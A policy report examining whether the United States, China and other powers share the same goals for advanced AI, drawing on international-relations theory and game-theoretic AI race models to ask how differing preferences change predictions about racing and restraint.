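# Do rival powers want the same things from advanced AI?

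## Background: the rivals, the race and what counts as a goal

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Politicians and journalists in both countries often describe this as a race, which implies that both governments want the same thing, to finish first. Whether they do want the same thing from AI is less obvious, and is a separate question from who is ahead. The answer affects what they could agree to, because they have little to trade if both care above all about being first, but each might get most of what it wants if they care about different things. The same question arises for other powers. In this report, a power is any state, or the European Union, with enough weight to affect the development or use of advanced AI, which includes Russia, India and the Gulf states.

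### Where the two countries stand

Researchers call the most capable AI models at a given time the frontier. In December 2026, the public frontier models are American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models but keep them "closed", meaning that they don't release the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, mostly release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta has also done so in the United States. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses "open source" more strictly, for models whose developers also release the training data and code.

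China trails at the frontier of AI but leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

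The three-month figure is uncertain, and other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability, and its *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. If developers had fitted their models to the public questions, on purpose or not, that would produce this pattern.

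The gap also changes quickly. When K3.1 Pro came out in late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, above three American flagship models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on the same index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Lambert objects to any single number for the gap because it hides which capabilities the open models cover (*Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, 2026). Three months is a fair estimate of the gap on general tests but probably too short for hacking.

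### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Neither term has a fixed meaning. In autumn 2025, Froman wrote in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that Americans tend to define the contest as a race to AGI, which he described as self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power. By the usual definitions, that is closer to superintelligence. Since 2026 the White House has used "superintelligence" as its word for AI in general, as Liu and Widder (2026) also note in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*. An American official who talks about a superintelligence agreement with China may therefore mean ordinary AI.

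### The race argument

In words, the argument that rivalry over AI leads to danger goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever first builds AGI, or superintelligence, gains a large and perhaps permanent advantage over everyone else.
2. Each rival wants that advantage for itself, and wants it about as much as the other does. **(This is the shared goal.)**
3. Each believes that the other is trying for it and is close enough to win.
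4. Careful testing and safety research take time, and a rival can use that time to pull ahead.
5. So each cuts back on safety, and both end up running risks that neither would have chosen if it had been alone.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are claims about how the world works, and people argue over them with evidence. Froman questions the first, asking what would happen to put the winner in a categorically different position if both countries reach AGI perhaps six months apart. The third step rests on estimates such as the one he quotes from David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, who thought China was "maybe" three to six months behind. Step 2 gets much less attention. Formal models of the race often include it as an assumption in the payoffs, the numbers that rank outcomes by how much each player values them.

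A version of the argument works without step 2. A government that doesn't want to own a superintelligence may still fear a rival owning one, and race to prevent it, cutting the same corners. But it would be content if nobody built one, while a government that wanted one would be giving something up. A race driven only by fear of a rival can therefore be much easier to stop, even if it looks the same from the outside.

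### Goals, strategies, beliefs and constraints

A goal is an outcome that an actor values for its own sake. Political scientists call this a preference, and the standard guide to the term is Frieden's (1999) chapter *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*. *Actors and Preferences* defines an actor's preferences as its ranking of the possible outcomes of an interaction. The actor's strategy is the course of action that gets it as close as possible to the top of that ranking, given what others are likely to do. Within that interaction, the actor values a means only for the outcome it helps bring about.

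The choice also depends on the actor's beliefs about the world and its rivals' intentions, and on its constraints, such as a shortage of chips or money. A change in either can change a government's behaviour even when its goals stay the same.

Frieden's main example is a firm that wants protection from imports. It likes a quota best, then a tariff, then no protection. The government prefers free trade but dislikes turning constituents away. It will grant a tariff but refuse a quota. Knowing this, the firm asks for a tariff and gets it. Someone who saw only the request and the grant would wrongly conclude that the firm prefers tariffs to quotas and that the government prefers tariffs to free trade.

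What counts as a goal also depends on where the analysis starts. A study of how the firm lobbies can take its preference for quotas as given, but a study of why it prefers them would treat quotas as a strategy for making more money. Frieden describes these levels of analysis as boxes within boxes, and advises holding preferences fixed at one level at a time and saying which level that is.

This matters for the most common statement of purpose in AI policy, that a country must lead. Moravcsik's *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997) classes "global leadership" as a strategy, like maintaining the balance of power, and reserves the word "preference" for fundamental interests that do not depend on what other states are doing. Frieden has a similar complaint about realists, who hold that states maximise power. If the international system forces states to seek power, then power is a strategy, and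 realists have yet to explain what states want it for.

An American official who insists on leading in AI may thus value primacy, the position of being ahead of every rival, for its own sake, or may want the lead as protection from a China that would otherwise have it. Asking whether the official would still devote resources to leading if China dropped out could help distinguish the two motives. Moravcsik makes the same distinction about military spending. A state that spends more in response to an adversary's build-up is pursuing an old goal with a new strategy, whereas one that spends more because a new ruling elite is ideologically committed to taking territory has changed its goal.

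### A government that spends little on frontier training

A government that spends little on training frontier models may not want AGI. Or it may want AGI but think it is decades away, in which case spending now would be mostly wasted, or it may want AGI soon but lack the chips. Froman observed in 2025 that Chinese policy put less weight on large frontier models and more on integrating AI into factories and cities, "by choice or by necessity". China's spending figures are consistent with either explanation.

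The solution is to change one factor while holding the others fixed, and observe what the government does. Nobody can run that experiment on a state, but events sometimes come close, such as when export controls loosen, a domestic chip factory starts supplying chips, or a surprising result persuades officials that AGI is nearer than they thought.

| Why the government spends little | What it does if chips become plentiful | What it does if it comes to think AGI is near |
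|---|---|---|
| It does not want AGI | Puts the chips to other uses, such as running existing models in factories | Changes little, unless it fears a rival's AGI |
| It thinks AGI is far off | Changes little at the frontier | Moves the chips it has into frontier training |
| It lacks chips | Expands frontier training at once | Changes little, since it thought so already |

The "unless" in the first row is hard to apply because a government that races out of fear has the same budget as one that races out of desire. Only their responses to an offer of joint restraint would distinguish them. The frightened government should accept if it can check that its rival is complying, and the other should refuse. The chip test can also fail. A government might turn down foreign chips because it wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers, in which case its refusal would reveal nothing about its goals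 for AGI.

A government's statements are limited evidence of what it wants because, like its other actions, they may be strategic. Frieden gives the example of German leaders in the 1930s, whose many peace offers would have led an observer to infer that they wanted peace. A government that wants AGI has reason to downplay this to its rivals, and one that cannot get the necessary chips has reason to claim it never wanted AGI. Private records are better evidence, but archives tend to open long after the decisions that matter.

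Chinese developers' releases in 2026 show how easily an observer could misread their goals. From late July until late October they released only "Flash" models, which favour speed and low cost, and no "Pro" flagships, according to the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("Chinese models were quiet for two months; did Kimi K3.1 Pro save face?"). In early October this might have looked like a loss of interest in the frontier, but Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro. She Zongming names computing power and money as the handicaps, which suggests that a lack of resources held back at least that firm. The episode is weak evidence about the government in Beijing.

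The same commentary also makes the opposite error. It mocks the big American labs for calling for a slowdown in frontier AI while launching one flagship model after another, as though the launches proved the calls insincere. The calls may be insincere, but a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will also keep launching models if it expects that nobody else will slow down.

### Two kings and one city

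Even if we knew exactly what each side wanted, we still wouldn't know whether they could live with each other's aims, because wanting the same thing can set them against each other. Immanuel Kant illustrated this with King Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V, who both wanted Milan. Francis reportedly pledged, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also."

Moravcsik offers a more exact test, whether one side's pursuit of its goal makes the other worse off. If it doesn't, the two can coexist with little friction. If it unavoidably does, they are deadlocked, and there is little both could gain by bargaining. Many real cases fall in between, and each side would do better by trading concessions than by acting alone. The test doesn't depend on how similar the goals are, so similar goals can be compatible or incompatible, and so can different ones.

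- **Same goal, compatible.** Neither government wants a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. If one of them prevents it at home, the other is safer as well.
- **Same goal, conflicting.** Both governments want to be first. This is Milan again, since only one can be.
- **Different goals, compatible.** One government wants the most capable model in the world and the other wants AI in every factory. Each could have its wish in full.
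- **Different goals, conflicting.** A ruling party wants no chatbot within its borders to weaken its authority, and a foreign government wants its own country's uncensored models in use everywhere.

How well any of these cases fits the United States and China is an empirical question, and one kind of case can turn into another. The factory example holds only while the two governments are not competing for the same inputs. If they are, they can come into conflict over how to achieve their goals even when the goals themselves are compatible. Froman describes how this can happen. Washington restricts the advanced chips that China would need to try to build AGI, and Beijing has tightened its control over the minerals and magnets that American industry would need.

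Frieden mentions a common hypothesis that countries with more similar interests are more likely to cooperate. It would have failed in Milan, which Francis I and Charles V fought over because both wanted it. For AI, it is more useful to ask how much each side's success would harm the other, and different goals may well reduce that harm.

### Who "China" and "America" are

"China wants" and "America wants" are shorthand. People and organisations inside a country have goals, and domestic politics determines whose goals the government acts on. Moravcsik treats the state as a representative institution that coalitions capture and recapture. Every government represents some groups more fully than others, even a dictatorship, which may represent only a narrow bureaucracy or one tyrant. A government also does not always act as one body, since ministries, courts and central banks can each run a partly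 separate foreign policy. Frieden adds that few theories let us work out a nation's preferences directly. It is better to start with firms, groups and individuals and then ask how institutions combine their wishes, though Frieden concedes that this is daunting.

With open-weight models, firms' aims are easier to see than governments'. Moonshot may have a plain commercial reason for giving its weights away. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that publishing them could spread Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, far beyond the company's own computers and help it compete with American rivals that keep their weights private. That reason would hold even if Beijing had no opinion on the subject. In the United States, Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that if open-weight models came to dominate, the result could be "full AI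 communism", which he regards as a nightmare, but Amazon publishes weights. America's aims for open-weight models depend partly on which of its companies the government listens to.

Officials and the public can also react differently. Liu and Widder compared reactions to R1, the model with which the Chinese startup DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025. They focused on the American chips behind it, which Nvidia had built to a reduced specification for sale in China. US government documents treated the chips as a chokepoint with gaps, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, presented them as proof that a blockade had failed. American Reddit users were mostly interested in Nvidia's share price. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu cheered DeepSeek on but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

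Liu and Widder argue that officials invoke the race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and later cite the results as proof that the race is real. They studied public texts, so they cannot say what Trump or Xi privately values. But if they are even partly right, a speech about winning is often aimed at a legislature or budget office at home, which makes it weak evidence of a national goal.

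The shorthand also goes out of date, because voters or rivals can replace a government with one that may want other things. Frieden advises treating this as a new game with new players, rather than as the same player changing its goals partway through the old game.

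## How race models build in identical goals

A formal race model expresses the race argument in game theory. The modeller sets each player's payoffs and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If the modeller gives all the players the same payoffs, the modeller has assumed that they share a goal.

### The 2013 model

Most later work cites a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model works like this:

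1. A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team picks a safety level *s*, from 1 (every precaution) to 0 (none).
3. Each team's score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. A team can therefore make up for a lack of skill by dropping precautions. When *µ* is small, the teams are close in skill and dropping precautions helps a lot.
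4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. The losers' safety levels don't matter.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and *1 − e* if another team's AI works.

The *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's success. In the model, every team has the same enmity towards every other team.

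In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, since developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Winning is worth *s × e* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team's expected gain is *εse/µ*. But the team already had a *1/n* chance of winning, and in that case the reduction only adds a risk *ε* of disaster, so its expected loss is *ε/n*. The team stops reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s = µ/(en)*. The chance of disaster is then *1 − µ/(en)*, or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

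If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s = x/(en − e + 1)*, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is *1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))* so long as *µ* is below *en − e + 1*. If everyone knows everything, only the gap *Δ* between the best team and the second-best matters. The best team sets its safety at *Δ/e*, again up to 1, and wins. For two teams with *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

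| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Extra teams usually increase the danger. They were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when teams know the least.

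"Racing to the Precipice" mentions in a footnote that enmity could differ between teams, but doesn't work out what would follow. Suppose everyone knows everything. A runner-up that is *Δ* behind can then win only by choosing a safety level at least *Δ* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s* and the runner-up's enmity is *e*, the runner-up gets at most *s − Δ* by undercutting and *s(1 − e)* by letting the leader win, so it undercuts only if *s* is above *Δ/e*. The leader's enmity makes no difference.

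With a gap of 0.2, a runner-up with an enmity of 1 forces the leader down to a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the runner-up's enmity is 0.25, the leader can stay at 0.8. So if China is the runner-up, the prediction depends on how much Beijing minds an American success and whether Washington knows this. How much Washington would mind a Chinese success doesn't matter. This holds only with full information, but it shows how much a model can miss by assuming the same *e* for both sides.

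### Where newer models assume symmetry

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to copy the most successful strategy. They all compete for the same prize, sacrifice the same amount to be safe and gain the same speed by skipping safety. In a short race where unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, there is a dilemma only if an unsafe developer's risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Within that range, unsafe behaviour spreads even though developers would be better off if they were all safe. Below it, the speed is worth the risk for everyone, and above it, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. In this model, then, identical goals lead to a harmful race only for some combinations of speed and risk.

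Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that must each decide whether to deploy an AGI before the other does. The AGI is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy and is safe with probability *π*. If it isn't safe, it ruins both states, at a cost of *D* to each. The second state gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

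- for deploying first, *(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*
- for coming second, *SπV − (1 − π)D*

The ruin term, *(1 − π)D*, is in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state prefers to go first once *V* exceeds *I/((1 − 2S)π)*, however large *D* is. But going first has a positive expected value only once *V* exceeds *(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)*. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With *S* = 0, *π* = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *D* = 10, the region runs from *V* = 2 to *V* = 12. Doubling *D* extends it to 22, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring any state from deploying.

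Tan contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual caution becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The players in the RAND model are deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's are already in one and each assumes the other is accelerating.

Both of Tan's states have the same *V*, *S* and *D*. They may differ in how safe they think each AGI would be, and a state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's will hurry even more. Tan leaves to future work the case where *D*, the harm from ruin, differs between the states. The difference would probably change little, because each state's own *D* appears in both of its payoffs and so cancels out, regardless of the other state's *D*.

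A difference in how much the states want to deploy would matter far more. A state can come second only if its rival deploys. Tan points out that a state could go back to weighing the prize against the ruin if it could confirm that its rival would be technically unable to deploy for a long time. A rival that could deploy but didn't want to should have the same effect, provided the first state could be sure of this. In the numerical example, the first state would then wait until *V* reached 12 instead of deploying at 2.

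Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give two competing economies the same goal. Each economy's security payoff is its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* is a positive "rivalry coefficient". Alignment work, which keeps AI systems acting as humans intend, slows the growth of capability, so both economies cut it to the minimum. Catalini and colleagues present this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected.

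The model uses one *ψ* for both economies, but giving each its own wouldn't change what they do, because *ψ* multiplies the rival's capability, which an economy in this model can't affect. Each would maximise its own capability even if *ψ* were zero. They race because neither payoff includes safety. The shared *ψ* does affect whether both would be better off slowing down. If both slow down by the same amount, each loses from its own delay and gains *ψ* times as much from its rival's, so both come out ahead only if *ψ* is greater than 1. When *ψ* is below 1, both prefer racing together to slowing together, unless they count some cost of unsafe AI that the payoff function leaves out. Game theorists call that ranking deadlock, and it gives the two sides no reason to negotiate a slowdown.

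Deadlock also appears in the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In a single round, two unsafe players get 2 points each and two safe players get 1 each. But the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both can therefore expect more points from safety if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. Two governments in this position that thought the risk was 5% would both reject an agreement to slow down, even a perfectly enforceable one.

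Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a symmetric model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in both states' interest. Each state either races or pauses. It gets 1 if it wins safely, *1 − W* if its rival wins safely, and *−C* if anyone loses control. *W*, the winner's advantage, does roughly the job of Armstrong and colleagues' enmity. A racing state that wins avoids catastrophe with probability *s*, set at 0.85, and a pausing state that wins always avoids it. Racing also improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on *B = (1 − s)/σ*, where *σ* measures technological uncertainty. If *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both do the same thing, then a state:

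- pauses alongside a pausing rival if *C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1*
- pauses even against a racing rival if *C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1*

For two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16. If the harm from losing control is less than 0.76 times the value of a safe win, both states race. If it is more than 2.16 times that value, both pause. Between the thresholds, each state does whatever it expects the other to do.

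Roussel and colleagues let the two states differ in capability but give them the same *W* and the same *C*. They list unequal beliefs about *C* as future work and don't discuss unequal values of *W*. But each state's thresholds contain only its own *W*, so the formulas can handle two different values. Suppose *C* is 0.5 and one state's *W* falls to 0.3 because it wouldn't much mind the other winning. That state now pauses whatever its rival does, and the other, still at *W* = 1, races alone. The two states here are equally capable and differ only in what they want, whereas Roussel and colleagues get the same outcome from a gap in capability.

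At least one recent model allows unequal payoffs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start with two firms that have the same profit function and later let the functions differ. They ask when the firms can keep "pacing" forever, which means advancing AI only as fast as safety research allows. Each firm threatens to race for good if the other breaks away. When the risk of disaster is low enough to make that threat credible, pacing can last if and only if each firm, judged by its own profits, does at least as well from pacing together as from racing together at every point. The firms can have quite different reasons for pacing, but it cannot last if either firm prefers a joint race. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

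### One game with different rivals

A small example shows the effect unequal goals can have. Two sides, A and B, each either race or restrain. A's preferences, from best to worst, are racing alone, joint restraint, a joint race and restraining alone. B could be one of three types, labelled competitive, relaxed and wary in the table. Higher numbers are better.

| Outcome for the side concerned | A | Competitive B | Relaxed B | Wary B |
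|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **What happens** | | Both race | A races, B restrains | Both race |

A races whatever B does, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if B doesn't race, and 2 instead of 1 if B does. A competitive B reasons the same way, so both get 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the only one of the three games that a model with identical payoffs for A and B can represent.

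If B is relaxed, it ranks a joint race below every other outcome, including being left behind, so it shows restraint no matter what A does. A then races alone and gets its favourite outcome, while B gets a payoff of only 2. The difference in goals prevents a joint race here but doesn't produce joint restraint.

If B is wary, it wants joint restraint most of all. But it would rather race than be left behind, and A is certain to race, so B races too. An observer would see two sides racing, just as if B were competitive, and might well conclude that they had the same goal.

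If B could see that A had held back, a competitive B would race alone, while a wary B would hold back too. Either type would sign an enforceable agreement on joint restraint, because both prefer that to a joint race. B's willingness to sign therefore rules out deadlock but doesn't show which type B is. A wary B would keep to the agreement even without enforcement, as long as it expected A to do the same.

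If both sides are wary, the game becomes an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Joint restraint and a joint race are both Nash equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. If a side thinks the other will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint has an expected payoff of *4p + (1 − p)* and racing has an expected payoff of *3p + 2(1 − p)*, so restraint is better only if *p* is above one half.

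That threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If restraining alone meant being conquered, and was worth −10 instead of 1, each side would need to be more than 92% sure that the other would restrain before doing so itself. Two governments could easily fall short of that confidence even if both preferred joint restraint to every other outcome.

Some writers think the AI race is already like this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for the same structure. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds something similar in a race between two firms, where trust is each firm's confidence that the other is rational. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. If this describes Washington and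 Beijing, their goals are both identical and compatible, and the problem is what each believes about the other.

### The case for assuming symmetry

Identical payoffs are a practical starting point for modellers because they keep the mathematics short and make clear which assumption produces which result. Armstrong and colleagues say their simple version is enough for useful insights, and their finding about information is a good example, since few people would have guessed it. A symmetric model can show that rivals with these payoffs would race, but not that the United States and China have these payoffs. The unequal versions above suggest that the answer can change a great deal if they don't.

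Structural realists, who explain what states do mainly by the absence of any authority above them, offer a deeper defence. Kenneth Waltz argued that competition pushes states to imitate whatever works for their rivals. John Mearsheimer went further, arguing that because no state can be sure of another's intentions, even one that only wants to survive does best to gather as much power as it can. On this view, insecurity will push Beijing into the race whether it wants superintelligence or better factories.

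The wary B supports this. It has different goals from A but races anyway, so a modeller who wrongly gave it A's payoffs would still predict its behaviour. The relaxed B counts against it, because that B restrains itself even though there is no authority above it either. The two types differ only in whether they prefer a joint race to being left behind. A realist would reply that no great power can be relaxed about AI, since one that falls behind might lose its independence. That may be true, but it depends on how large and lasting the winner's advantage would be, which the lack of a world government doesn't settle. Even where realists are right about how states behave, a model with the wrong payoffs can mislead anyone who wants to change that behaviour. For example, it would predict that B will cheat whenever it can get away with it.

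In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that states that want only safety can end up arming against each other, because much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever Britain intended. Similarly, an AI system that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's.

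Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to illustrate the basic problem. The hunters eat well if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. In the international version, each state ranks mutual disarmament first, being armed alone second, an arms race third and being disarmed alone last, as the wary B does. Jervis adds that cooperation is harder for states than for the hunters, because a government that is content today can't bind its successors. Even a rival that believes in its good intentions therefore has some reason to arm.

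Racing is therefore poor evidence of a wish for primacy. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article on Jervis's essay, says one of his two main arguments is that states with basically compatible goals can still end up at war. But this doesn't show that any particular state wants only safety. Jervis also thinks the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when a state could survive being cheated. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, officials who opposed a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. They disagreed about how dangerous it would be to hold back alone, and people with the same goal could have been on either side.

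Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a railway, Britain would gain. If both Britain and Russia built one, Britain would be no better or worse off, apart from the money spent. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum's conclusion therefore favours building. Jervis points out that it leaves out the case where neither side builds.

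The competitive B and the wary B differ only in how they rank joint restraint, the outcome missing from the memorandum. Both prefer racing alone to a joint race, and a joint race to restraining alone, so nobody could tell from the memorandum which type Britain was. Official documents that discuss only what happens if a rival gets ahead in AI have the same gap, so they can't show whether a government wants to win or would be happier if nobody raced.

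A wary government may also struggle to prove that it is wary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and a rival that doesn't know whether the state would use that advantage to override its sovereignty. The first state may be restrained or unrestrained, so the model does allow for different goals. The first state tries to signal restraint because a rival that fears for its sovereignty may attack before the first state gains the advantage.

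## Being first to superintelligence

A government can want very capable AI without caring whether another country's AI is better. A government that wants primacy wants its own AI to rank first. If everyone's models became twice as capable overnight, a government that wanted capability would gain a great deal, but one that wanted only primacy would gain nothing because the ranking would be the same.

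Some Chinese labs may want AGI but be happy to come second. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe, but that they see themselves as fast followers. He said they expect American labs to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and plan to use that work.

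### What Washington and the American labs want

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. According to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?*, the plan's stated aim is to "achieve global dominance" by backing private companies, building infrastructure and getting other countries to adopt American systems. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan's claim that winning is "imperative" for the United States and its allies.

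The government website *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* now describes "a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". It uses the term in the White House's broad sense, which an order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to the website, the country with the largest "ecosystem" will win because it will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

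The policies fit this broader meaning. A companion site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, highlights three orders: one applies AI to science across 15 federal agencies, one speeds up permits for data centres, and one promotes exports of American chips, models and standards. In October 2026, Trump also set up a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton to coordinate the government's work, as Gulf News reported in *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. These measures could help an American company reach superintelligence first, but none is a government project to build it. The closest thing to an official call for such a project came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

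Officials give at least two reasons for wanting to lead. One is the website's argument about standards and profits, which would apply even if China had no interest in AGI. The other is fear of a Chinese lead, which would disappear if China dropped out. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Both reasons treat the lead as a means to something else, so primacy is a strategy by Frieden's definition. But officials have promised to win so often that some may now value the lead for itself.

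Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. They think timing matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Qian recounts in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Amodei described this cycle in January 2026 and that Altman's target for fully automating it is 2028. If each generation speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could grow to years. A company that believes this has a strong reason to be first that a company expecting steady progress lacks.

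So the government mostly wants a dominant industry, while the companies want AGI. They also differ in what they say about speed. Big American labs have made the calls for a slowdown that She Zongming mocked, while the government's website promises victory. But on the day of the September order, the administration obtained a voluntary safety agreement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The companies' talk of a race can also be self-serving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has used the contest with China to argue against rules on training with copyrighted material.

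### The case that Beijing is not trying to be first

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published by The Wire China in September 2025, argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first while American companies chase superintelligence. The Chinese government has published no date by which it wants AGI, and researchers have not found a state crash programme to build it. The closest thing to a target is the 2017 national AI plan's aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That goal is about rank, but it covers AI as a whole rather than AGI specifically.

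In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, Chinese planners promise to "explore development paths" towards AGI. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The planners use much stronger language elsewhere, calling for "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips. The difference suggests that they are not seeking a crash effort on AGI. Qian adds that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

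Influential people in China have also argued against chasing AGI. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more to China than pursuing AGI, and Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei has a similar view. Their argument is about priorities, and someone who expects AGI next year could agree with it. The policy scholar Jiang Yuhao has doubts about the technology itself. In October 2026, Jiang argued that current models can handle only explicit, repetitive tasks, and that huge spending has done little for productivity outside the technology sector. AI's recent results in mathematics make the first claim hard to defend, but it is relevant here because a prominent Chinese scholar still held it.

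Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, according to *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社). This is weak evidence of China's aims, because a government that trails at the frontier has good reason to object to one country dominating AI, whatever it would do if it led.

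### The case that it is

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but denies that the state has played down AGI. It argues that China pursues both at once and backs several routes to AGI: large language models, brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and other machines. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (2025) documents state support for embodied AI, which several leading Chinese scientists consider the most likely route to AGI. On this account, a subsidy for factory robots can be intended to advance AGI research as well as AI adoption.

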